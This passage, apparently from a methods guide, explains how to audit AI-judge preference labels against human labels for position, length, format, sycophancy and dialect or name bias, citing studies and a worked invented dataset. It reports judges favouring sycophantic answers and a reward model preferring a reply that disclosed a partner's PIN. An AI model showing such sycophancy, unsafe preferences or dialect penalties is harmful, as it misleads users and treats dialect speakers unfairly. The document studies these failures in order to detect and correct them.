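| T2I-DPO | Generated images | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Vibe-Arena | Landing pages | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| T2V-Preference | Generated videos | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| TTS-Preference | Synthetic speech | 0.01 | 0.02 |

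Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2, and MultiPref is the only one of the five datasets that qualifies. The margin grows as human agreement falls, so at very low agreement even a judge that labels at random can pass. In their simulations, such a judge never passed when the human alpha was above 0.1, but it passed in 6–12% of runs when the alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62–92% of runs below 0.05. A pass on the speech dataset would therefore be almost no evidence that the AI labels can replace human ones.

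On MultiPref, Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha from 0.28 to 0.33, so it agreed with people better than they agreed with each other. The two GPT-5.6 models lowered alpha to 0.24, a drop within the margin of about 0.07 before allowing for sampling error. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 8B lowered it to between 0.12 and 0.19. These drops exceed the margin, so the three models could not have passed with the default prompt. The choice of judge therefore matters a good deal for text preferences, and a small model is a risky default.

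Omar and colleagues say that about 100 items are often enough. The claim applies to judges that passed with 300 items, and for all but one of them, the smallest sample that produced a pass averaged between 70 and 150 items. Many of these judges raised human agreement, which makes it easy to pass. A judge that is only about as good as a person, like the invented one, can need far more items. For a preference dataset with two options, a test on 100 pairs is enough to approve an excellent judge but will often reject an acceptable one.

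Developers should also run the test separately on each topic that matters. Calderon and colleagues found that models could replace people in describing the colour of skin lesions but struggled with their shape. On the invented advice pairs, the judge matches people 59% of the time, which gives a kappa of only about 0.14 if model A's answers win about as often there as elsewhere. The 270 labelled advice pairs are enough to start with, but the developers should first check that the human alpha for advice is above 0.2. If it isn't, people's labels are too inconsistent to validate any judge on that topic.

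### Truth, rare errors and labelling alone

Like any comparison with human labels, both tests miss the errors that people and the judge share. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when labels are categories, the ideal judge under their test always predicts the majority vote. If the majority prefers confident falsehoods, the ideal judge does too. Omar and colleagues' simulations show that a judge can also be less likely to pass because it avoids a human mistake. They made the simulated people prone to a particular wrong label on each item. Better judges with the same tendency passed 100% of the time, to the nearest percent, while better judges without it passed 91% of the time.

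Rare errors barely affect the result, however serious they are. Suppose the judge prefers an answer with a dangerous drug dose in three of the 600 pairs, and all three people reject it. Each error lowers the mixed alpha by about 0.002, so together they reduce the margin by about an eighth. At the same rate, the 50,000 labels would contain 250 such errors. An error that affects one pair in 1,000 has a 55% chance of not appearing in the sample. The developers should read all 68 pairs where all three people agree and the judge disagrees with them, since its worst mistakes are most likely to be there. They should also search the full dataset for dangerous topics instead of relying on a random sample.

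Passing the AltRA-Test shows only that the judge can serve on a panel of three, where two people can still outvote it. Developers usually want to make a larger change, as in the invented dataset, where the judge labels 49,400 pairs alone. The main simulations also gave the judges only random errors, whereas a real judge with the same alpha may have a label bias.

### Testing within groups

The standard AltRA-Test draws its labels from everyone, so the largest group has the most influence. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups with different views. A judge that followed the larger group usually passed the test, but when that group dominated, a judge that faithfully followed the smaller group rarely passed, even if its labels were less noisy than people's.

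Their group-wise variant runs the same steps with labels from one group at a time, and developers can require a judge to pass in every group. They tried it on DICES-350, where 123 people rated every conversation, using 13 overlapping groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Of the four judges that passed with everyone's labels, only Gemma 3 12B passed in all 13 groups. The other three failed in the group of 22 Latinx raters, and one also failed in two other groups. The judges failed narrowly, and running 13 tests makes a chance failure more likely, so the failures are a reason to collect more labels from those groups, not proof that the judges misrepresent them.

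The variant requires three labels from the same group on every pair it uses. The invented dataset has only three labels per pair, and these can come from people in any group, so the existing sample is of little use. Testing five groups on 100 pairs each would take 1,500 new labels, nearly as many as the whole reference sample.

Another variant suits developers who want the labels to preserve the ordinary spread of human opinion. A judge fails if it raises agreement by more than the margin or lowers it too much. This variant also needs far more data. In simulations with a slightly wider margin, judges exactly as noisy as people passed only 7% of the time with 100 items and 52% with 300. Most preference training uses a single label per pair and discards the spread, so this variant is more useful for studying opinion than for checking a reward model's training data.

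### The direction of the disagreements

The developers can use counts they already have to get a first indication of which way a judge's errors lean, which neither test measures. The judge prefers model A's answer in 390 pairs, and the human majority prefers it in 342. With 468 matches, the judge must have picked model A in 90 of the 132 disagreements and model B in 42. If its errors had no consistent direction, each count would be about 66, plus or minus 11. The judge is rewarding something in model A's answers that people value less, but the developers can't tell from the overall agreement figures whether it is length, formatting or something else.

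## Finding out whether labels reward length, format or position

A judge can match people on most pairs and still favour a surface feature, because the feature may affect its choice only when the two answers are close in quality. For example, a judge that estimates quality well but adds a small bonus for length will still choose an answer that is clearly better, but will choose the longer one when the two are nearly equal. Length also tends to accompany quality, so even a judge that only counted words would have matched people on 64% of the *AlpacaEval* pairs in which one answer was noticeably longer.

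### Swapping the answers

The cheapest test needs no human labels. The developers of the invented dataset draw 2,000 pairs at random and have the judge compare each pair in both orders. The verdict changes on 260 pairs, an order-flip rate of 13% (95% margin of error: 1.5 percentage points). Swapping two answers can't change which is better, so the order decided the verdict on those pairs. At that rate, about 6,500 of the 50,000 labels depend on which answer the judge read first.

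Suppose the judge chose whichever answer came first on 190 of the 260 pairs, and whichever came second on 70. Its position bias, the share of all verdicts that went to the first answer minus one half, is

$$\frac{190-70}{2\times 2{,}000} = 0.03$$

A judge whose flips went equally in both directions would score zero here, however often it flipped, so developers should report both numbers.

The harm depends on how the developers ordered the answers when they made the labels. If they randomized the order, the 6,500 labels are random and add noise. If they always put model A's answer first, A would win 190 of the 260 pairs instead of about 130. That would give A 1,500 extra wins across the dataset, and the reward model would learn to reward whatever distinguishes A's writing.

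Some flips aren't caused by order, since a judge's verdict may also change when the same pair is repeated in the same order. Repeating a few hundred pairs unchanged gives a baseline for these flips. But a judge that gives the same verdict every time may still be biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, and Qwen 3 8B had both the highest test-retest reliability (0.992) and the largest position bias (0.192). Gemini 2.5 Pro had the smallest bias, at 0.002. Newer models were not always less biased: GPT-5.4 scored 0.083, while GPT-4o, nearly two years older, scored 0.045. Norman and colleagues had switched off GPT-5.4's built-in reasoning, which may have worsened its score. The median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder benchmark whose questions have objectively correct answers.

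*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) compared flip rates with accuracy for four Qwen3 models and four releases of MiniMax's M2 model on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons. The weakest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, had an order-flip rate of 0.320, while the MiniMax models had rates of 0.117 to 0.147. A second probe padded answers with harmless filler and found a verbosity bias of 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for MiniMax.

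Across the eight judges, accuracy and flip rate had a correlation of −0.957, but this result comes from one dataset and two model families, and the newest MiniMax release still changed 14.7% of its verdicts. Yang, Hou and Yang therefore recommend that every report relying on a judge include a reversal test and a padding test. They also recommend logging how often the software fails to read a verdict. In their own debate experiments, an unreadable first-round verdict counted as a vote for answer A, which can be mistaken for position bias.

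A judge's position bias can change with the layout of the prompt, so developers can't look it up as a fixed trait. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 news articles. DeepSeek-V3.1 picked whichever summary came first, in both orders, on 52% of pairs when the article came before the summaries, but on only 7% when the article came last. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article.

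Position bias also depends on the kind of text being compared. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a position bias of only 0.041 on MT-Bench. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), its verdict changed with the order of the summaries in 908 SummEval comparisons, and in 794 of those it chose whichever summary came second. A swap test should therefore use the same prompt, layout and kind of answers as the original labeling.

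Letting the judge declare a tie did not work well on its own. When the judges gave a single overall verdict, a tie option increased order disagreement in six of eight settings, partly because judges switched between a tie and a winner when the order changed. When Zarei and colleagues had the judges score four criteria separately, adding both a tie option and a written analysis before the verdict cut order disagreement by 44–65%. However, the judges then named the same winner in both orders on only 9–29% of comparisons. That may be acceptable for a preference dataset, where near-ties produce near-random labels anyway, but the developers would need many more pairs to get 50,000 labels.

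### Where the judge and people disagree

A judge that often picks longer answers isn't necessarily biased, because length, unlike order, should sometimes affect the verdict. In the news experiment, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons, and 57% once every summary had to be about a tenth as long as its article. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), the longer answer won 53.7% of 149,290 comparisons. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the verdict and the difference in length for all 21 of their judges. They conclude that verbosity bias is now small, but caution that they used a single set of judging instructions.

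None of these figures compares the judge's preference for length with people's. If the better answers in a benchmark tend to be longer, a fair judge's scores should correlate positively with length, and a correlation of zero might indicate a bias against length.

The reference sample supplies the missing comparison. On the 132 pairs where the invented judge and the human majority disagree, the judge chose the longer answer 92 times and the shorter one 40 times. If it were no keener on length than people are, each count would be about 66. The gap, in standard errors, is

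$$\frac{92-66}{\sqrt{132\times 0.5\times 0.5}} \approx 4.5$$

Chance would almost never produce such a lopsided split.

The 468 matching pairs cancel out, and across the whole sample of 600 the judge chose the longer answer on 52 more pairs than people did, or 8.7%. At that rate, the full dataset has about 4,300 more labels for longer answers than it would have with human labels (95% range roughly 2,500 to 6,200). If people chose the longer answer in 330 of the 600 pairs, the judge chose it in 382. A reward model with length as its only input would then fit a bonus of 0.56 for the longer answer from the judge's labels, compared with 0.20 from the human labels.

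Like the agreement tests, this one misses any preference that people and the judge share. It also doesn't show that length is the cause. The judge also sided with model A in 90 of the 132 disagreements, and A's answer was the longer one in 110 of them. On those 110 pairs, a preference for length would lead to the same verdict as a preference for something else in A's style (perhaps one that the judge shares, if the judge and A are related). On the other 22 pairs, the two preferences would lead to opposite verdicts, but the judge chose the longer answer 12 times and A's answer 10 times, which is too even a split to show which preference is responsible.

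### Matched pairs that differ in one feature

To separate the two explanations, the developers take 300 of model B's answers and have a language model write a longer version of each without adding information. The judge and three people then compare the two versions in random order. Suppose the judge picks the longer version in 62% of pairs and the human majority picks it in 41%. The gap is 21 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points if the judge and the human majority differ on 43% of the pairs. Model A's style can't explain the gap, because model B wrote all the originals. The developers then repeat the test with headings and lists. The judge picks the formatted version in 71% of pairs and people pick it in 69%, so the judge favors formatting about as much as people do.

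The same design works for dialect or names, where the question becomes one of fairness between groups.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025) ran this kind of test on five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. They used 100 questions per feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models. They generated the sycophancy questions to express an opinion, such as one about whether modern art is lazy. They tested vagueness with technical questions about language research, which deserve specific answers.

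A model that rewrites an answer to change one feature tends to change other things too. It may fix a clumsy sentence, for example, and a judge might then prefer the new version for that reason. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o write a version with more of the feature, then rewrite that version to remove it. They compared these two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. This removes differences due to rewriting in general, but not every unwanted difference. In their example for length, the longer answer about exercise adds a recommendation of 30 minutes a day and a claim about cortisol, so the two answers differ in content as well as length.

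Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. They were crowdworkers for every feature except vagueness, which three of the paper's authors judged themselves. Two measures compare a model with these people:

- Skew is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with more of the feature. It is meaningful only next to the same figure for people.
- Miscalibration is the share of pairs on which the model and the human majority choose differently.

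A model can have the same skew as people and still be badly miscalibrated if it picks flattering answers as often as they do but on different questions.

The paper tested four open reward models and three language models used as judges. On average, the reward models' preferences differed from people's on 39.4% of pairs.

| Feature | Skew of reward models | Skew of people | Change in miscalibration after repair, in points (95% range) |
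|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much lower | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | a little below people's | about 50% | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The results for jargon and structure show why the human column matters. The reward models chose the jargon-heavy version less than half the time, but people chose it only a fifth of the time, so the models still favored jargon more than people did. Both the models and people nearly always chose the structured version, so the models' preference for structure roughly matches people's.

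The three judges were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all now old. They differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also preferred the sycophantic version in about 75–85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about 50%. An audit of AI labels should therefore test whether they favor sycophancy, even though the reward models in the table did not overvalue it.

### From the training data to a repair

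All four reward models were trained on the same preference collection, Skywork, so Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the biases in 2,500 of its pairs. When only one answer had a list-like structure, it was the labelled winner 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. On the matched pairs, the presence of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

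This is consistent with training turning a mild imbalance in the labels into a strong habit, but nobody retrained the models on a balanced version of the data to test this. The imbalance was also larger for structure, where the models matched people well, than for jargon, where they did not. An imbalance in the labels is a reason to run a matched-pair test, but it doesn't by itself show that the labels are wrong.

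To repair the reward models, the researchers made counterexamples from the training data. They took pairs in which neither answer had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the losing answer, and kept the original winner. They then trained each model further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, mixing in some ordinary conversations for structure and jargon. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. RewardBench scores hardly changed, so the repair did not noticeably damage the models' general ability to pick better answers.

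With only 100 pairs per feature, the drop in miscalibration is clear only for jargon and vagueness. Miscalibration rose slightly for structure and sycophancy, perhaps by chance. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the rise to overcorrection. In their account, the models had not favoured these features more than people did, and the counterexamples trained the models to avoid answers that people often like. The developers of the invented dataset should therefore add counterexamples for length but not for formatting.

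### Searching for biases that nobody has listed

Matched pairs can test only the features that somebody thought of. Two methods search the labels for others.

Findeis (2026), in *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence*, describes Inverse Constitutional AI, a method that infers rules that could have produced a set of labels. A language model reads one labelled pair at a time and proposes short rules that might explain the choice, such as preferring the more polite answer. The method groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. A model then applies each remaining rule to many pairs, choosing an answer or marking the rule as irrelevant. The method keeps the rules that best reproduce the labels and, by default, drops any that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs.

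Findeis left out that last step when looking for biases, because it would have discarded rare ones. The search generated 400 candidate rules from 1,000 pairs. Findeis picked out the suspicious rules by hand and tested them on about 13,000 human-labelled pairs from three datasets. A rule that favours numbered lists applied to only 12% of the *AlpacaEval* pairs, but chose the labelled winner in 73% of those. A rule that favours overly long answers applied to 80% of the pairs and chose the labelled winner in only 52% of those.

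The other method starts from the answers instead of the labels. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, subtract the embedding of one answer from the embedding of the other and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This is a small neural network that describes each difference with a few features from a fixed list, here about four out of 32. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a description of it, such as "uses emojis". Another model checks the description on up to 300 further pairs. Only then do the labels come in, through a regression:

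$$P(\text{first answer wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma\,\ell)$$

Here $z$ is the strength of the feature in the first answer relative to the second, and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. A large $\beta$ means the feature predicts the label even between answers of equal length.

In votes from Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 points, while refusing lowered it by 31. Many of those refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, so the labels rewarded unsafe answers. Movva and colleagues report that their method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI, which missed the preferences for unsafe answers. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is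 right. The rule-based search may be better for mathematics and code.

Neither method shows that a feature caused the labels. In Community Alignment, a dataset about values, answers that stressed environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. Most of the annotators were politically centrist or left-leaning, and the examples suggest that they rejected these answers because sustainability was irrelevant to the user's request. A reward model could still learn to give answers about sustainability lower scores even when the subject is relevant.

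Most of this work looked for biases in human labels. To audit an AI judge, developers can run the same search on the judge's labels and on human labels for the same pairs, then compare the results. Findeis did this for MultiPref with a list of 40 traits. Each trait's strength is Cohen's kappa between the trait and the labels, multiplied by the share of pairs where the trait applies.

| Trait | Experts (two samples) | Non-experts (two samples) | GPT-4 Turbo |
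|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |

The judge rewarded length more than experts did, but hardly more than ordinary annotators did. If similar annotators labeled the invented reference sample, a disagreement test might miss a length bias that experts' labels would reveal.

The autoencoder suits the invented dataset because it learns its features without labels. The developers can train it on all 50,000 pairs of answers and use the 600 human-labelled pairs only for the final comparison. With 32 features and the usual 5% threshold, one or two will look like biases by chance, so each suspect feature needs its own matched-pair test on new pairs.

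### When length or structure deserves to win

A longer answer should win if the extra text helps the person who asked, and that depends on the request. In the Chatbot Arena data that Findeis analysed, voters favoured verbosity in song lyrics (a strength of 0.20) and in résumés and cover letters (0.16), but slightly favoured concision in professional emails (0.10). A single penalty on length would improve the labels for emails and damage those for résumés. If the judge prefers emails that are too long and songs that are too short, the two errors can also cancel out in an average.

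The developers should therefore split their matched-pair results by type of request and correct the judge only where its preference differs from people's. Some cases can be decided from the request alone, without asking people which answer they prefer. If the user asks for a hundred words, a three-hundred-word answer fails, and if the user asks for step-by-step instructions, a numbered list is part of a good answer.

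People also differ in which format they prefer. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators in Community Alignment prefer paragraphs to lists, although the majority strongly prefers lists. Labels that always favour lists would match the majority but train the policy to use a format that nearly a fifth of those annotators don't prefer. For a harmless preference like this one, letting users choose may be better than changing the labels.

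Human preference is a doubtful standard when labellers are in a hurry, because a long, neatly formatted answer can look thorough to someone who doesn't read it closely. For factual and practical requests, developers can give each version of an answer to a different group of people and measure how quickly and accurately they find what they need. If the longer version doesn't help, preferring it is a bias, even if most labellers share it.

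## Testing whether labels are fair across groups of people

A judge with no bias towards length or position may still mark an answer down because it is written in a dialect, or read a message as more hostile because of its author's name. Labels are fair if they do not change, and are not wrong more often, because of the group associated with a text or its author. Some researchers also ask whether labels reflect what each group prefers. Testing these requirements takes different data, and a dataset can meet one while failing another.

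### Three requirements that can conflict

| Requirement | What it asks | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance | Does the label stay the same when only the group cue changes? | Matched pairs, and people who can confirm that both versions mean the same |
| Equal errors | Is the judge wrong equally often on each group's texts? | Trustworthy labels on enough pairs from each group |
| Representation | Do the labels match what each group prefers? | Labels from members of each group on the same pairs |

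Most of the evidence concerns African American English (also called AAVE or African American Language), a dialect with its own consistent grammar. Suppose a judge ignores dialect and picks the better answer in 90% of easy pairs and 60% of close ones. If 80% of the pairs with standard English prompts are easy, but only 50% of those with African American English prompts are, its accuracy is 84% for standard English and 75% for African American English. The judge is invariant because dialect doesn't affect its verdicts, but it still makes more errors on African American English. A judge can also have equal error rates without being invariant, if a penalty on dialect happens to correct as many verdicts as it makes wrong.

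Invariance conflicts with representation when groups want different things. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Finch and colleagues in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less desirable than one that used standard English. If the two chatbots' answers differed only in dialect, an invariant judge would rate them equally, while a judge that represented those speakers would prefer the standard version. Other speakers may feel differently.

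Equal error rates can also conflict with representation, because the labels used to count errors may mostly reflect one group's preferences. If 80% of labellers belong to one group, that group holds the majority in about 90% of randomly drawn trios. A judge scored against those trios' majority votes could be equally accurate on everyone's prompts and still keep choosing answers that the smaller group dislikes.

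Invariance is the natural requirement for correctness and safety labels, since a right answer stays right in any dialect. Representation matters more for labels of tone and style. Developers should choose a requirement for each kind of label before they see any results.

### A matched-pair audit of dialect

The developers of the invented dataset test invariance in five steps:

1. Draw 400 pairs and pick one answer from each at random. The other answer is its fixed rival.
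2. Rewrite the chosen answer in African American English without changing its content.
3. Have speakers of the dialect check the rewrite.
4. Have the judge compare each version with the rival, keeping the answers in the same order both times.
5. Count how many verdicts change in each direction.

| | Dialect version wins | Dialect version loses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard version wins | 142 | 70 | 212 |
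| Standard version loses | 26 | 162 | 188 |
| Total | 168 | 232 | 400 |

The standard version beats the rival 53% of the time and the dialect version 42%. Only the 96 changed verdicts show an effect of dialect. If dialect made no difference, about half of them would go each way, so the gap in standard errors is

$$z = \frac{70-26}{\sqrt{70+26}} \approx 4.5$$

Under McNemar's test, which compares paired verdicts, chance would produce such a lopsided split less than once in 100,000 audits. The penalty is 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of 4.7. Treating the two sets of verdicts as unrelated samples would have lowered z to 3.1, because differences in difficulty between the 400 prompts would have counted as noise.

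As with position bias, the developers should report both the share of verdicts that changed (24%) and the net penalty. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports both a signed difference and an average absolute difference.

Kondapally and colleagues had three language models rate the same 2,019 tweets in African American English and standard English on traits such as intelligence and politeness. The models generally rated the African American English versions worse, and the gap usually grew when a model saw both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by 52%. The increase was not consistent in other Llama models, and rating a tweet's politeness is a different task from choosing the better answer. But preference labels come from side-by-side comparisons, so the developers should also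 show the judge both versions of the same answer and ask which is better. The test with a fixed rival is closer to ordinary labelling, since models A and B will seldom answer in different dialects.

As a control to help show what the judge is reacting to, the developers can rewrite the same 400 answers in informal standard English and repeat the audit. If those versions lose just as often, the judge penalises informality in general. That may still disadvantage some groups more than others, but it needs a different correction.

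### Checking that the rewrites keep the meaning

A name swap leaves the rest of the text untouched, but a dialect rewrite can change what a sentence means. In African American English, "she be working" means she works regularly. If a careless rewrite uses it for "she is working right now", a change in the judge's verdict may be justified.

Mire and colleagues used ten automatic grammar rules that three speakers of the dialect had checked on more than 2,500 sentence pairs. The speakers accepted at least 91.4% of the changes made by each rule. Mistakes can still add up in long answers. If an answer needs five changes and each independently has an 8.6% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is 36%. Mire and colleagues also changed spellings to imitate pronunciation. In an earlier check of that method, linguistics students who spoke the dialect gave the rewrites 4.69 out of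 5 for preserving meaning but 3.01 for naturalness, so a judge might mark down a rewrite because it sounds artificial.

Comparing embeddings is a cheaper but cruder check. In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) found an average similarity above 0.98 between standard texts and rule-based rewrites in five dialects. The average was 0.92 between tweets in African American English and standard versions written by people, and 0.41 between unrelated texts. However, standard tweets with some letters swapped scored 0.956, so the measure partly reflects surface resemblance. It would catch a rewrite that had lost the original topic, but probably not one that misused "be".

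*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) proposes a measure that separates a model's bias from changes of meaning in the rewrite. It also reports that all six models tested preferred to continue a text in standard English even when the text so far was in African American English.

With only 400 answers, the developers can have speakers read every rewrite. Suppose the speakers reject 40, which account for 12 of the 70 losses and 2 of the 26 gains. Among the remaining 360 answers, 58 verdicts change from win to loss and 24 from loss to win. The penalty falls to 9.4 points and z to 3.8, so bad rewrites explain only a small part of the effect.

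### Correcting for many tests

A full audit covers several dialects, many names and more than one topic, so some apparent biases will be due to chance.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the effects an audit reports. The developers sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and find the largest rank $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\times 0.05$$

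They then report the effects with the $k$ smallest p-values. Suppose the smallest of 20 p-values are 0.000007 (the dialect result above), 0.004, 0.006 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. The limits for the first four ranks are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01. The fourth p-value is above its limit, so the developers report three effects. Holm's method, which limits the chance of even one false alarm, would keep only the dialect result. Developers can use Benjamini–Hochberg to search for problems that they will test again, and Holm's method to support a final claim that a particular bias exists.

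### Names and dialect in 19 models

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) is the largest audit of AI labels for racial bias so far, covering more than 4 million judgements by 19 models from nine organisations.

The first experiment used 211 short self-introductions, such as one from a person who enjoys quiet moments at home. Törnberg inserted first names associated with Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic or White people, 40 names per group, and asked the models 39 yes-or-no questions about the person. Each comparison paired a minority name with a White name of the same gender. The second experiment, which used no names, compared 15 self-introductions and 20 angry or frustrated messages in standard English with versions in African American English, made by applying nine documented features of the dialect's grammar.

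The table gives the average change, in percentage points, in how often the models answered yes.

| Question | Black name instead of a White name | African American English instead of standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Is the person hireable? | +3.1 | −30.5 |
| Is the person self-disciplined? | −6.0 | −14.8 |
| Is this an educated speaker? | −2.0 | −68.8 |
| Is the tone professional? | −0.9 | −77.4 |

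The dialect effects were large and consistent. All 19 models rated the dialect versions as less professional, less educated, less hireable and angrier, 18 rated them as more toxic, and 16 rated them as less intelligent. Llama 4 Maverick associated 22% of the dialect introductions with prison and none of the standard ones. The fact that many workplaces expect standard English doesn't justify the intelligence ratings or the association with prison, though some people would use it to defend the ratings for professional tone.

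Names had much smaller effects, and these followed familiar stereotypes. Seventeen models rated people with Asian names as more intelligent, but 18 rated them as less confident. Eighteen rated people with Hispanic names as more likely to be poor, and 18 rated people with Black names as more aggressive. People with names from any of the four minority groups scored lower on self-discipline.

The exception was hiring, where every model rated people with Arab and Black names as more hireable than people with White names, the reverse of what experiments with human employers have found. For Arab names, the gap averaged 7.6 points and was statistically significant in 12 models. Törnberg suggests that developers trained their models against the best-known form of discrimination and overcorrected, leaving less visible forms in place. The experiment did not compare models before and after such training,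 so this remains a hypothesis. An audit that tested only names and hiring would have found bias in favour of Black applicants and missed the 30-point penalty for their dialect.

The evidence on names is weaker than the number of judgements suggests. Only 116 of the 2,964 combinations of model, question and group passed the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. For aggression and Black names, the results for 18 of the 19 models went in the same direction, but only one result was significant by itself. That much agreement would be very unlikely if the models' errors were independent, but all the models judged the same texts and probably learned from similar data. The choice of names also adds some doubt, because an embedding model helped to pick them and the Arab list includes Arlene and Rajesh, a common Indian name.

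The dialect experiment uses few texts, and asking about each one many times doesn't make the set more varied, but the results are convincing because the effects are so large. The cues are American, and the newest models tested, such as GPT-5, date from 2025. The experiment also has models judge people rather than compare answers. The results are still relevant to preference data, because a judge that treats dialect as toxic or unprofessional is likely to apply the same standard when it chooses a harmless or well-written answer.

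### Why a human reference sample misses these effects

Törnberg warns that comparing AI labels with a small set of human labels is unlikely to reveal such biases. If 5% of the 600 pairs in the invented reference sample contain African American English, the developers have only 30 relevant pairs. The margin of error on the judge's agreement with people is then about 15 points, which is too wide to detect the 11-point penalty. Each text also appears in only one dialect, so the developers can't see whether the verdict would have changed in the other dialect. If the human labellers share the judge's bias, its errors will look correct when compared with their labels.

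The developers would need a far larger sample to detect effects as small as those of names. For an 80% chance of detecting a two-point effect, they would need about 9,800 unrelated texts from each group. If they instead compare pairs of texts that differ only in the name, and changing the name changes 10% of verdicts, about 2,000 pairs are enough. This test needs no human labels, and the 4,000 AI verdicts would cost less than $40 at Lambert's price.

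### Dialect bias in reward models

Mire and colleagues tested whether reward models make more errors on African American English. They took 1,843 pairs from RewardBench, leaving out programming questions, and translated the prompts and both answers into the dialect. After translation, the 17 reward models picked the labelled winner less often, by an average of 4 points. The drop was significant for 12 of them under McNemar's test with Holm's correction. The same pairs appeared in both dialects, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the gap.

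In one pair, the user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. A reward model scored the refusal higher in standard English, but in the dialect version the higher score went to the answer that gave the PIN as 1234. The test works only if the original label is still correct after translation, which is a safe assumption for a case like this but less certain for questions of style.

Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of standard and dialect versions of the same answer. When a program had made the dialect version, all 17 models scored standard English higher, even if the user's prompt was in the dialect too. With 2,365 human-checked pairs, mostly tweets, six models scored standard English higher, nine scored the dialect higher and two showed no clear difference. Tweets are unlike chatbot answers, and the researchers had to score them with an empty prompt, which could partly explain the different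 results. But the results also fit the suspicion that part of the penalty is for rewrites that sound artificial.

*The Dialect Tax* reports that the gap between dialects also varies with topic and training stage. Elle gave ten reward models the same correct answer to a reasoning problem, with the problem written in either standard English or African American English. Averaged across models, the answer scored higher with the standard version for algorithm problems (by 0.43) and higher with the dialect version for logic (0.08) and planning (0.14). The gap for mathematics was not significant. Every model favoured standard English on some topics and the dialect on others. Among the reward models from one developer, the gap was 0.41 in favour of standard English for a base Llama model and 0.19 in favour of the dialect after instruction tuning. The effects were all small, but they give the developers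 of the invented dataset another reason to report results separately for coding, writing and advice.

Elle's measurements may not carry over directly to preference labels, because changing the prompt might raise or lower both answers' scores equally and leave the label unchanged. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that a reward model gave an identical answer a higher score when the prompt named a white or male person. If both answers' scores rose equally, the label wouldn't change. But the paper also reports an effect that doesn't cancel out: the reward model gave higher scores to answers tailored to the version of the prompt it was scoring, so it would train a policy to answer the two groups differently. To test for this in preference data, the developers can change the name or dialect in the prompt, keep both answers the same, and count how often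 the winner changes.

### When the labellers' backgrounds matter little

By contrast, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, concluded that under-representation of particular groups is not a substantial concern when models label data. They compared labels from three models with those of individual people in four datasets about toxic, offensive or polite text, and tested whether a person's gender, race or education predicted agreement with the model. These traits hardly predicted agreement, with estimated probabilities ranging only from 0.46 to 0.55, and the favoured group varied. For example, the models agreed more with white annotators about offensiveness but more with non-white annotators in one of the toxicity datasets. How much people disagreed with each other about a text was by far the best predictor of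 whether a model agreed with an individual annotator.

This result is compatible with Törnberg's because Törnberg changed the cue in the text, while Brown and colleagues compared the people who labelled it. Suppose 5% of texts are in a dialect, the judge mislabels an extra 11% of those, and every group of annotators agrees on the right labels. The judge's agreement then falls by about half a percentage point with every group. Comparing the groups would show no difference, even though the judge treats dialect speakers' texts unfairly.

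*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) supports the finding that background predicts little about a single label. Annotators' demographic traits explained about 8% of the variation in labels of sexist tweets, while the content of the tweet mattered most.

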